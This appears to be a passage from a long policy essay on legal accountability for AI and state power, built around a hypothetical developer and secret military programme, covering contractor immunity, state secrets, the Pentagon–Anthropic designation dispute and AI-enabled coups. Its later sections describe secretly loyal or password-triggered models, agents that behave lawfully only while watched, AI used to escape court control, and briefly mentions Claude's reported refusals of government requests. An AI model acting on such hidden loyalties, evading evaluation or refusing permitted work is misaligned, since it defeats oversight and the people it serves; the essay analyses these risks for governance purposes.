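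Two months after *GEO*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) to extend this protection to a contractor accused of disobeying the military. A Taliban operative working for Fluor had built a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan and killed five people. The army blamed Fluor for supervising him poorly. The Court voted six to three to let an injured soldier sue the company, because the army had neither ordered nor authorised the lax supervision. It compared Fluor to a firm that sells the government an air conditioner with a specified cooling capacity but decides how to build it.

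Larkfield may be in the same position. The Defense Department can specify how often Tidewater's agents must succeed against a simulated network, but nobody can write precise specifications for everything a trained model will do. If Larkfield chose the training method and the safeguards, the hospital could probably sue it for negligence.

To protect itself, Larkfield could tell officials about every weakness it knew of in its containment plan and ask them to approve the plan line by line. That would give the government useful information. But if the officials approved a bad plan, Larkfield would have a defence under *Boyle* and the government could rely on the discretionary-function exception, so the hospital would have nobody to recover damages from.

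Other laws also protect government suppliers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which presidents have used to put government orders ahead of private ones, protects companies from damages and penalties that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection applies most clearly when a customer sues over a delivery that was late because the company had to fill a government order first. It is less certain that the Act would protect Larkfield if it carried out a government order carelessly.

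Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, if a contractor uses a patented invention for the government with the government's authorisation or consent, the patent owner can claim compensation only from the United States and cannot get an injunction against the contractor.

| Claim against Larkfield | If it works for itself | If it works for the government |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's claim for carelessness | Ordinary state law applies | The same, unless the government directed the harmful conduct |
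| A customer's claim for late delivery | Larkfield may owe damages | It has a defence if a federal order caused the delay |
| A rival's patent claim | Damages, and possibly an injunction | The rival can seek money from the United States |
| A state penalty for breaking its safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation in California | It may have a defence if a federal order required the breach |

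Larkfield would gain most by persuading the government to adopt its main training run as a federal project, because a valid federal order to carry out the ninety-day run would override the state statute that forbids it. A contract to supply chatbots to the Department of Agriculture would not protect the company's other work.

Congress could give contractors more protection from lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists that option and points to the law on atomic weapons testing. That law requires people injured by a testing contractor to sue the United States instead, under the FTCA and subject to its exceptions. Larkfield might lobby for a similar law on AI. It could also ask the government to reimburse it for any damages. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After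 High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were preparing to rethink their prices after *Hencely*.

### Crimes, presidents and pardons

Suppose the president uses Tidewater to steal an election opponent's emails. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using core constitutional powers, such as the power to pardon, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and no immunity for private acts.

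Prosecutors could argue that spying on an opponent is a candidate's private act. The president would reply that directing an intelligence programme is an official act, and under the ruling, courts may not consider motive when deciding whether an act is official. If the act was official, prosecutors would have to show that the case posed no danger of intruding on the president's functions. The majority feared that without this protection, presidents would govern timidly and prosecute their predecessors. Democracy Forward's *The People's Guide to the U.S. Supreme Court* (2025) quotes Sotomayor's dissent, in which she wrote of her "fear for our democracy".

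Officials and Larkfield's engineers do not share the president's immunity, so they might refuse to break the law for fear of prison. But the president can pardon a federal crime as soon as someone commits it, even before charges, and could promise the pardon beforehand. A presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes, so Ohio could prosecute an official for breaking into computers there, although federal officers have a defence if federal law authorised what they did and they reasonably thought it necessary.

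The threat of federal prosecution therefore deters officials most when they doubt that the president will pardon them as promised. A later administration could prosecute anyone without a pardon, but for most federal crimes it would have to bring charges within five years of the offense.

### Suing other governments

If a foreign government's agents had attacked the Ohio hospital, the case would fall under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which lets people sue foreign states in American courts over commercial activity and over some injuries in the United States. But in *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had happened abroad. The hospital would probably lose for the same reason. The Toronto clinic also cannot sue the United States, so American courts may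 offer no compensation for a cross-border attack in either direction.

The United Kingdom's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government over its employees' carelessness. Service members have also been able to sue since 1987, though a minister can restore the earlier ban on their claims for warlike operations. The Act prevents judges from issuing injunctions against the Crown in ordinary civil cases, but in *M v Home Office* (1993) the House of Lords held that courts could issue them against ministers when reviewing government decisions. The Lords also upheld a finding of contempt against the home secretary, who had decided not to obey a judge's order to bring a deported asylum seeker back to Britain.

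China's Administrative Litigation Law allows suits over many decisions by officials but excludes acts of state in areas such as national defence and foreign affairs. A Chinese equivalent of Tidewater would almost certainly fall within that exclusion, so victims would not get to argue about whether a particular test was military.

### Does immunity still make sense?

The main argument for immunity is that voters elect a government to decide how much risk to accept in defending the country, and a damages suit lets one judge reconsider that decision with hindsight. Officials who fear lawsuits may choose the policy that is easiest to defend in court over the best one. Taxpayers also pay the damages, and if Tidewater had shut down a thousand hospitals, they would owe an enormous sum for a decision that few of them knew about. Justice Samuel Alito argued in his *Hencely* dissent that even a suit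 against a contractor can bring military judgements before a court.

According to this argument, the political system will help victims when courts cannot, and sometimes it has. People who lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada sued the government, and in 1984 a judge ruled for ten of them. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1987 because planning the tests was a discretionary function. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, 28 years after the last atmospheric test there. Marines and their families who drank contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, in North Carolina, between 1953 and 1987 had to wait until 2022 for a law that let them sue.

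In both cases the victims could campaign openly, and politicians had reasons to listen to them. Victims of a secret programme may not know whom to blame, and publicity might not help them if a decisive advantage let the government stop worrying about elections. The FTCA and the APA are also ordinary statutes, so a government that controlled Congress could repeal both waivers without defying any court.

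## State secrets and judicial deference on national security

A person with a valid claim against the government still has to prove it, and the government may hold most of the evidence. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep that evidence out of court. Even when judges see the evidence, they tend to defer to officials about what national security requires.

### How the government keeps evidence out of court

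Suppose the Ohio hospital sues the United States over Tidewater, the fictional secret programme whose AI agents shut the hospital down, and asks for the logs of the test. To withhold them as state secrets, the defence secretary must personally consider the matter and formally claim privilege. Since 2009, Justice Department policy has also required the attorney general's approval and forbidden using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, but the department can change that policy.

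The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The judge usually reads a classified statement that the hospital's lawyers cannot see, and may inspect the logs too. But the Supreme Court has told judges not to insist on reading the documents if the circumstances already show the danger. The more the hospital needs the logs, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim. If the judge accepts the claim, the hospital cannot have the logs, however badly it needs them.

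The hospital can continue its case using other evidence, such as records from its own network. Courts dismiss the whole case if the plaintiff cannot prove its claim without the secrets, if the government cannot present a valid defence without them, or if a trial would be too likely to reveal them. The hospital could therefore lose even if it had enough public evidence to prove its claim, because the government's best defence was classified.

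### The accident report in *Reynolds*

Most of these rules come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. The widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the air force's accident report. The air force would not show it even to the judge, so the judge ruled for the widows. Without reading the report, the Supreme Court accepted that it might reveal details of the equipment and reversed the decision 6–3.

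The air force declassified the report in the 1990s, and an engineer's daughter found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the air force's failure to fit heat shields meant to prevent such fires, but it contained no secrets about the electronic equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, alleging fraud. An appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that the air force could have meant to protect information about the bomber itself. That is possible, but the report would also have helped the widows prove negligence, and the courts had let the air force withhold it without any judge checking it.

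### Secret contracts and secret prisons

Under an older rule, courts dismiss some suits before anyone has to claim the privilege. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who said President Lincoln had hired him as a spy sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the existence of such a contract was a secret. If the government refused to pay Larkfield for its work on Tidewater and Larkfield sued, a court might dismiss the suit for the same reason.

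In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to places where interrogators tortured them. The government was not a defendant, but it joined the case to claim the state secrets privilege. Although much of the story was already public, a federal appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five because the company could not defend itself without risking the disclosure of secrets.

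In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege to information that was already public. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence to Polish prosecutors about his treatment at a CIA prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that he was held there, but the CIA had never confirmed it, and the Supreme Court held that the contractors' testimony would amount to confirmation. Foreign intelligence services have reason to avoid a partner that cannot keep their cooperation secret. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, objected to judges being "ignorant as judges of what we know to be true as citizens".

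A day later, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Court considered three Muslim men's claim that the FBI had sent an informant to spy on their mosques in California. A 1978 statute lets judges privately review surveillance material to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. An appeals court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed but did not decide whether the privilege should end the men's case. Congress could still replace the privilege with a clearer law.

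Nobody publishes a complete count of how often the government claims the state secrets privilege, and many claims never lead to a published opinion. In *State Secrets and Executive Power* (2005), William Weaver and Robert Pallitto found a handful of reported cases before 1977 and dozens over the next 25 years. Judges had rejected very few of the claims. Donohue later found more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009.

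### Proving that someone is watching

Secrecy can also stop a lawsuit at the first step, when plaintiffs must show they have standing to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The plaintiffs regularly spoke to people the government was likely to watch. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception of their own messages was "certainly impending".

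The majority thought the plaintiffs' fear of surveillance depended on several guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get approval from the surveillance court, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and capture the plaintiffs' side of the conversation. Only the government knew whether any of this had happened. Some plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to avoid using the phone, but the Court said people could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never occur.

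Just over three months later, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). One was a court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now prove that the government had its records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the call-records programme, and Congress voted the next month to end it.

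A leak does not always enable a plaintiff to get a ruling on the merits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used public information to persuade an appeals court in 2017 that it had plausibly alleged NSA surveillance of its communications. The government then claimed the state secrets privilege, and the same court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2021.

Britain has a tribunal that can examine the intelligence agencies' secret files and investigate complaints from people who cannot prove they were watched. But the tribunal had existed for 15 years before it first ruled against the agencies, in 2015, and that case arose from documents Edward Snowden had leaked.

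### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, argued that safety restrictions set by the AI developer Anthropic endangered national security. The dispute took place largely in public, so two courts could examine the government's reasons without the obstacles that defeated Wikimedia's lawsuit.

Anthropic's terms prohibited the Defense Department from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted the terms to permit "all lawful uses" instead. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply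 Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never before applied such a designation to an American company.

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3 and relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

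| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Much the same, but also extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early request to block it | Granted on March 26 | Refused on April 8 |
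| Final ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. In her final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, in which it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and the risk that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations. But the evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

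The government's conduct also undermined its case. On March 4, a day after the designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic about new contract terms and said "we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with his description of the company as an unacceptable threat. She also found that the 3252 statute gave Hegseth no power to cut Anthropic off from military contractors' unrelated business. She wrote that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish the government's critics.

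The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

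The broader statute made the government's case easier. The majority held that a supplier could "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court did not consider Anthropic's lack of a remote switch decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department could not keep using old ones forever. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

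Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion through deception, which did not describe a contractor openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

### How far the two courts trusted the government

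The rulings are compatible on the law, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They differ more over the facts. Both courts considered an episode in which an Anthropic executive asked about Claude's role in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit thought the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

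They also disagreed about the significance of Claude's past refusals. The appeals court noted that Claude had refused government users' requests more than once. Lin described one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model and said Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues for deference in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A judge is badly placed to predict how a model will behave in battle, and a mistake could get people killed. But the same uncertainty applies to every advanced model, so if it is enough to justify exclusion, the department could exclude almost any developer that displeased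 it.

Litigation narrowed the government's claims. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told Lin's court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, which Hegseth's announcement had appeared to forbid. But neither court could make the department buy Claude. The 180 days the department had allowed for removing Anthropic's products ended in early September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

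On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) agrees that the law could be used to coerce suppliers, though CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November.

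### Compelling or taking over a developer

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defence orders. This would have kept Anthropic working for the military instead of excluding it. A company that wilfully refuses such an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers face up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a judge for an injunction.

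It is less clear that the president could use the Act to remove a developer's restrictions. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not accept its usual terms. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government could answer that it wants the same product under a different contract. Lin found that Anthropic's limits for the department were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. If the government wanted a model trained to behave differently, Anthropic would have a better argument that this was a new product.

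Under the steel seizure case, a president would generally need Congress's permission to take the more drastic step of seizing a developer, but Congress has already given some. The Military Selective Service Act lets the president take possession of a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses certain defence orders. Congress wrote that power with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether it covers a data centre, and whether it also covers the model stored there.

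Courts might decide such a case too late. In December 1944 the army took over stores and warehouses belonging to the retailer Montgomery Ward, which had defied government orders in a labour dispute. The government returned them in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide whether the seizure was lawful. If officials seized a data centre for ten months, they could copy the model it held and keep the copy after returning the data centre.

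The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If Congress has authorised the seizure, the owner can usually sue only for the money. Buying all of Anthropic at its expected valuation would cost about $1.5 trillion, which would give Congress a reason to object. But compensation normally follows market value, and if Larkfield's newest model were still secret, the market price might be far below what the company was worth.

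### Whether the company's charter would survive

A developer's charter would probably not survive a government takeover in any useful form. If the government took only the model and the data centres, the company would keep its charter and its mission guardian but hold little except cash. The charter would still bind the company's directors, but they would no longer control the model, and it would not bind whoever did.

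The government might instead take the shares. It could then use a stockholder's ordinary powers, but Anthropic's Class T share would still let the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the board. To control the company, the government would have to take that share too, or persuade Congress to override the trust's rights.

If the government only placed a compulsory order, the charter would stay fully in force. The directors could challenge the order in court, but their duty to the mission would not entitle them to disobey a valid one.

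A government can also gain influence by agreement. In 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel and received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that let it veto certain decisions. If Larkfield accepted a similar deal to avoid a designation like Anthropic's, perhaps nobody would have standing to challenge it. Its directors could tell their guardian that the deal served the mission because the alternative was losing the company.

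### Who else can examine the secrets

Courts can hear secret evidence without making it public. A judge can close the courtroom and let lawyers with security clearances see the documents. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets prosecutors offer a summary in place of a secret document. If no summary would be fair and the government still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the charge. Civil plaintiffs have no such protection, and when secrecy makes their case impossible to litigate, they usually lose.

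Cleared lawyers also depend on the executive, which grants clearances and can revoke them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented his opponents. A federal judge struck down the order that May. Even a lawyer who keeps a clearance cannot show the client the classified evidence, so the hospital's engineers could not point out that a log was incomplete.

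The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges have approved secret surveillance since 1978, usually hears only from the government. It rejected 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its judges also send applications back for changes, so that figure understates their scrutiny. But their review depends on the applications being accurate and complete. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to watch Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The court had also approved the phone-records programme that an appeals court later found unlawful after hearing from both sides.

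A special court for secret AI projects would have the same weakness unless someone with technical expertise argued against the government. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside advisers, including technology experts, in important cases, so Congress has a model to build on.

Inspectors general investigate from inside their agencies and do not need a plaintiff with standing. They can read classified files and interview the engineers. But the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, and must then explain the decision to Congress. A president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. In September 2025, a judge ruled that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

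Congress's intelligence committees can go further than any of these bodies, because Congress can cut off a programme's money, but they still rely on the agencies to tell them what exists. In 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller on a secret NSA surveillance programme. Rockefeller wrote back that he could not evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator briefed on Tidewater in the same way would have even more trouble judging whether its agents were under control.

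The Constitution protects members of Congress, unlike other overseers, from being prosecuted or sued for what they say in the course of their legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. A member who revealed Tidewater this way could lose a committee seat, but the disclosure might give the hospital the evidence it needed to sue.

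## What changes when AI replaces the people who carry out orders

In the refusal example, Larkfield gains 30 units by defying a court order and loses 100 units times the share of its helpers who refuse to cooperate. Refusal by 30% of them is therefore enough to deter it, assuming Larkfield cannot replace them.

Suppose that AI takes over half of the helpers' work and never refuses an order. If everyone who remains walks out, Larkfield now loses only 50 units. To make it lose 30, 60% of them have to refuse. In general:

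required share = 0.3 / (1 − share replaced)

| Helpers that AI has replaced | Remaining people who must refuse |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% |
| 80% | No share is enough, because Larkfield loses at most 20 |

A court would lose its influence well before AI had replaced 70% of the helpers. In the original example, a clear ruling raised refusals to 55%. If AI has replaced half of the helpers and 55% of the rest refuse, Larkfield loses 27.5 units and still ends up 2.5 ahead. Larkfield comes out ahead despite the ruling once AI has replaced about 45% of the helpers. The real threshold may be lower, because the cautious workers may be less willing to walk out when most of the work would continue without them.

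The order in which AI replaces the helpers also matters, because a few of them could stop the training by themselves. Larkfield can't replace some of these, such as the staff of its bank and its electricity company, because it doesn't employ them.

AI that refuses illegal orders would reverse the result. If it did 70% of the work, Larkfield would lose 70 units by defying the court, even if every human helper cooperated. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so whoever trains the model largely decides how most of the workforce responds to an order.

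### AI that is loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have always needed others to help them, and describes three ways AI could remove that need.

The first is *open loyalty* to the head of an institution. A president might replace analysts, police dispatchers and drone pilots with AI systems that follow the president's instructions. Each replacement might be lawful and save money, but it would remove someone who could have refused an unlawful order.

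A model with a *secret loyalty* appears to work normally but serves someone its users don't know about. A few people at Larkfield could train a model this way and sell it to the army or the sheriff. Developers use their existing models to help build new ones, so the hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. If a judge later sent the sheriff to Larkfield's data centre, the sheriff might intend to obey and still fail, because the office's software was working for Larkfield.

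*Exclusive access* means a small group can use models far more capable than anyone else's. The group could put thousands of copies to work on hacking, weapons design and political strategy before outsiders knew the models existed.

Davidson and colleagues point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. The refusal formula gives every helper equal weight, so it may understate this danger. A government that had automated 5% of its armed forces might be able to seize the capital if that 5% included the units stationed there.

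Rome is an early example of how much the loyalty of ordinary soldiers matters. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that the historian Polybius admired Rome's constitution because the consuls, senate and assemblies could each check the others. In 88 BC the general Sulla marched on the city to keep his command. Nearly all his senior officers refused to take part, but his soldiers followed him and he took Rome.

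The secret-loyalty scenario depends on armed forces buying AI systems without finding out whom the systems obey. Generals have strong reasons to check, since an enemy might discover and exploit the same hidden instructions. Armed forces can also buy from several developers, so one compromised model does not control everything. But checking is difficult, and a government that wants openly loyal AI has no reason to look for a problem.

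### States that need their citizens less

People could lose their influence without anybody planning a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI did most of this, a government could neglect its citizens and still have money and an army. People who had lost their economic importance would find it harder to win political protection, and without that protection, harder to keep a share of the economy.

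The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If most income went to the owners of AI, the government would have more reason to keep a few companies content and less reason to worry about millions of workers.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares this to states that live on oil revenue. It exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments share a good deal of their oil money with citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy. It had free elections and independent courts before it found oil, which suggests that institutions are more likely to survive if they are strong before the money arrives.

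The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving while human influence declines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this assumption in several of them. But widespread unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or political collapse, any of which might interrupt AI development.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, courts could lose their importance without anyone disobeying them. A legislature that no longer needed voters' cooperation could lawfully narrow the right to sue or exempt an AI programme from liability. Judges would then apply the new statute, and the government would comply with every ruling.

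### What a court order could still reach

A judge who cannot get Larkfield's AI to stop may still be able to order others to stop supplying it, because AI needs physical equipment located in some state's territory. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes, and an electricity company can disconnect it. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and the machines that print their finest features come from one Dutch company, ASML.

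Switching off the original data centre may come too late if a copy of the finished model is already running on a few chips elsewhere. But a few chips can do only limited work at once. Larkfield would still need thousands of chips to replace a ministry's staff or run a large cyber campaign, and a court could look for those.

| Who holds the advantage | What a court order could still reach | What might defeat the order |
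|---|---|---|
| A leading company | Its data centres, electricity supply, bank accounts, chip deliveries and executives | It has already copied the finished model abroad |
| An indispensable company | New chip deliveries, payments and data centres used only for training | Officials fear that the company will cut off essential services |
| A company stronger than its state | Chip factories, banks and data centres in countries it does not dominate | It has stockpiled chips and generates its own power |
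| A government or a faction within one | Private contractors, suppliers and, against a faction, its budget | It runs the system from a guarded base with its own generators |

An indispensable company is harder for a court to shut down if it trains models and runs essential services on the same equipment. If Larkfield trains its forbidden model in the same building that serves hospitals, a judge can't cut the building's power without also interrupting the hospitals' service. The state could reduce this problem in advance by requiring companies to keep training and essential services on separate equipment with separate electricity connections.

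Foreign courts might have more success than domestic ones against a company stronger than its own state. A Dutch judge could bind ASML even if no American official dared to enter Larkfield's offices. But stopping deliveries of machines or chips would not disable the chips Larkfield already has, which might keep working for years.

If a government held the advantage, a judge could still order a private contractor's staff to stop work. The order would be most likely to succeed if only a faction of the government held the advantage, because a treasury official or an electricity company could side with the court. If the whole government ran the system at a military base with its own staff and electricity supply, the judge would again depend on the people at the base to obey.

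AI can also strengthen those who enforce the law. A public-interest lawyer could use it to search millions of documents obtained in discovery, much as Lawfare searched court records, and a regulator could use it to compare a company's electricity consumption with its declared training runs. The holder of a decisive advantage would have better AI than its opponents, but checking a suspicious record may be easier than concealing every trace of a large project. It would be a larger problem if the regulator rented its AI from the company it was investigating.

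A short lead would help the courts too. If rivals would catch up in six months, Larkfield would have to gain lasting control within that time or face the court again without its advantage. Officials who expected the lead to disappear would have less reason to risk prison for Larkfield. This argument fails if Larkfield's AI can speed up its own improvement enough to keep extending the lead.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

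If AI takes over officials' work, developers could try to make it refuse unlawful orders as a conscientious official would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for high-stakes settings such as government. A law-following agent would be loyal to its owner only within the law. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which does whatever its owner wants and treats the law as an obstacle.

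Suppose a court orders Larkfield to stop its training run, and the chief executive tells an AI agent to restart the machines. An AI henchman would obey, but a law-following agent would refuse, and so would every other copy of it.

O'Keefe and colleagues think AI agents should be bound by a broad set of laws, including central parts of constitutional and criminal law, but they don't expect an agent to treat every parking rule as absolute. *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an earlier version of the proposal, describes compliance with a "defined set" of human rules and calls following all laws hard and unnecessary. Someone must therefore decide which laws to include, and a government planning to abuse its power would have a strong reason to leave out the law that stood in its way.

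Existing law mostly places duties on people and companies, so a statute against hacking may not apply to an AI agent acting on its own. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities without legal personality. An unsettled inheritance, for example, can owe tax.

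*Who interprets the law* is harder to settle. If the owner's lawyers interpret it, they can approve whatever the owner wants. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. An AI agent that accepted this opinion as law could have helped with interrogations under that definition until the department withdrew the opinion in 2004.

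The agent could instead use published statutes and judgments to predict how an independent court would rule. Today's models can read ordinary legal language, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code. In serious and doubtful cases, the agent could stop until a judge had ruled. But the owner might show the agent a forged judgment or hide a real one. To guard against this, courts could digitally sign their orders, and agents could check a public register before doing anything drastic. An owner might still hide the purpose of an illegal project by dividing the work among many agents, each of which saw only a harmless part.

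*Verification* has to happen before people depend on the agents. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want governments to confirm that agents will obey the law even when someone tells them not to. Evaluators could give an agent thousands of illegal orders and count its refusals. If it refused all 3,000 out of 3,000, they could be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 similar orders. That still allows for almost 100 failures in 100,000 real illegal orders.

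The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent might appear to follow the law while evaluators watch and break it once oversight weakens. A secretly loyal model could be worse, because it might obey illegal orders only after receiving a password that no evaluator knew. An essay in Lawfare notes that Anthropic's researchers describe the strategies models learn as "inscrutable" and have found that models' stated reasoning is not always trustworthy.

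Some laws are unjust, and AI might enforce them more thoroughly than people would. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many northerners refused. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal doesn't require an AI agent to carry out every lawful order, so a developer could train it to refuse some lawful but cruel orders as well as illegal ones. Cruel orders are harder to define than illegal ones, and a government could accuse the developer of overruling elected lawmakers. Training AI to obey the law offers even less protection if the ruler can rewrite the law first, as Hungary's government did when it lowered judges' retirement age.

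The objection most relevant to a decisive advantage is that an owner can retrain the model. If Larkfield has a complete copy of the model and enough computing power, it can reward the model for obeying until the model stops refusing. A statute could ban this, but the state would have to enforce that ban against Larkfield too. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe law-following AI as "plausibly desirable".

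### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish rules that partly address this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists red lines, which OpenAI promises to uphold in every deployment, against using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". Attempting to cancel an election would presumably fall under the last of these, although the red lines do not mention coups by name. The same version barred models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", for instance by reporting a user to the authorities on their own initiative. That rule is compatible with the law-following proposal, because a model can refuse to help with a crime without becoming an enforcer.

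OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged. The highest-ranking rules in the new version put more emphasis on obeying applicable laws. The new version also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work, and to support human oversight, correction and shutdown.

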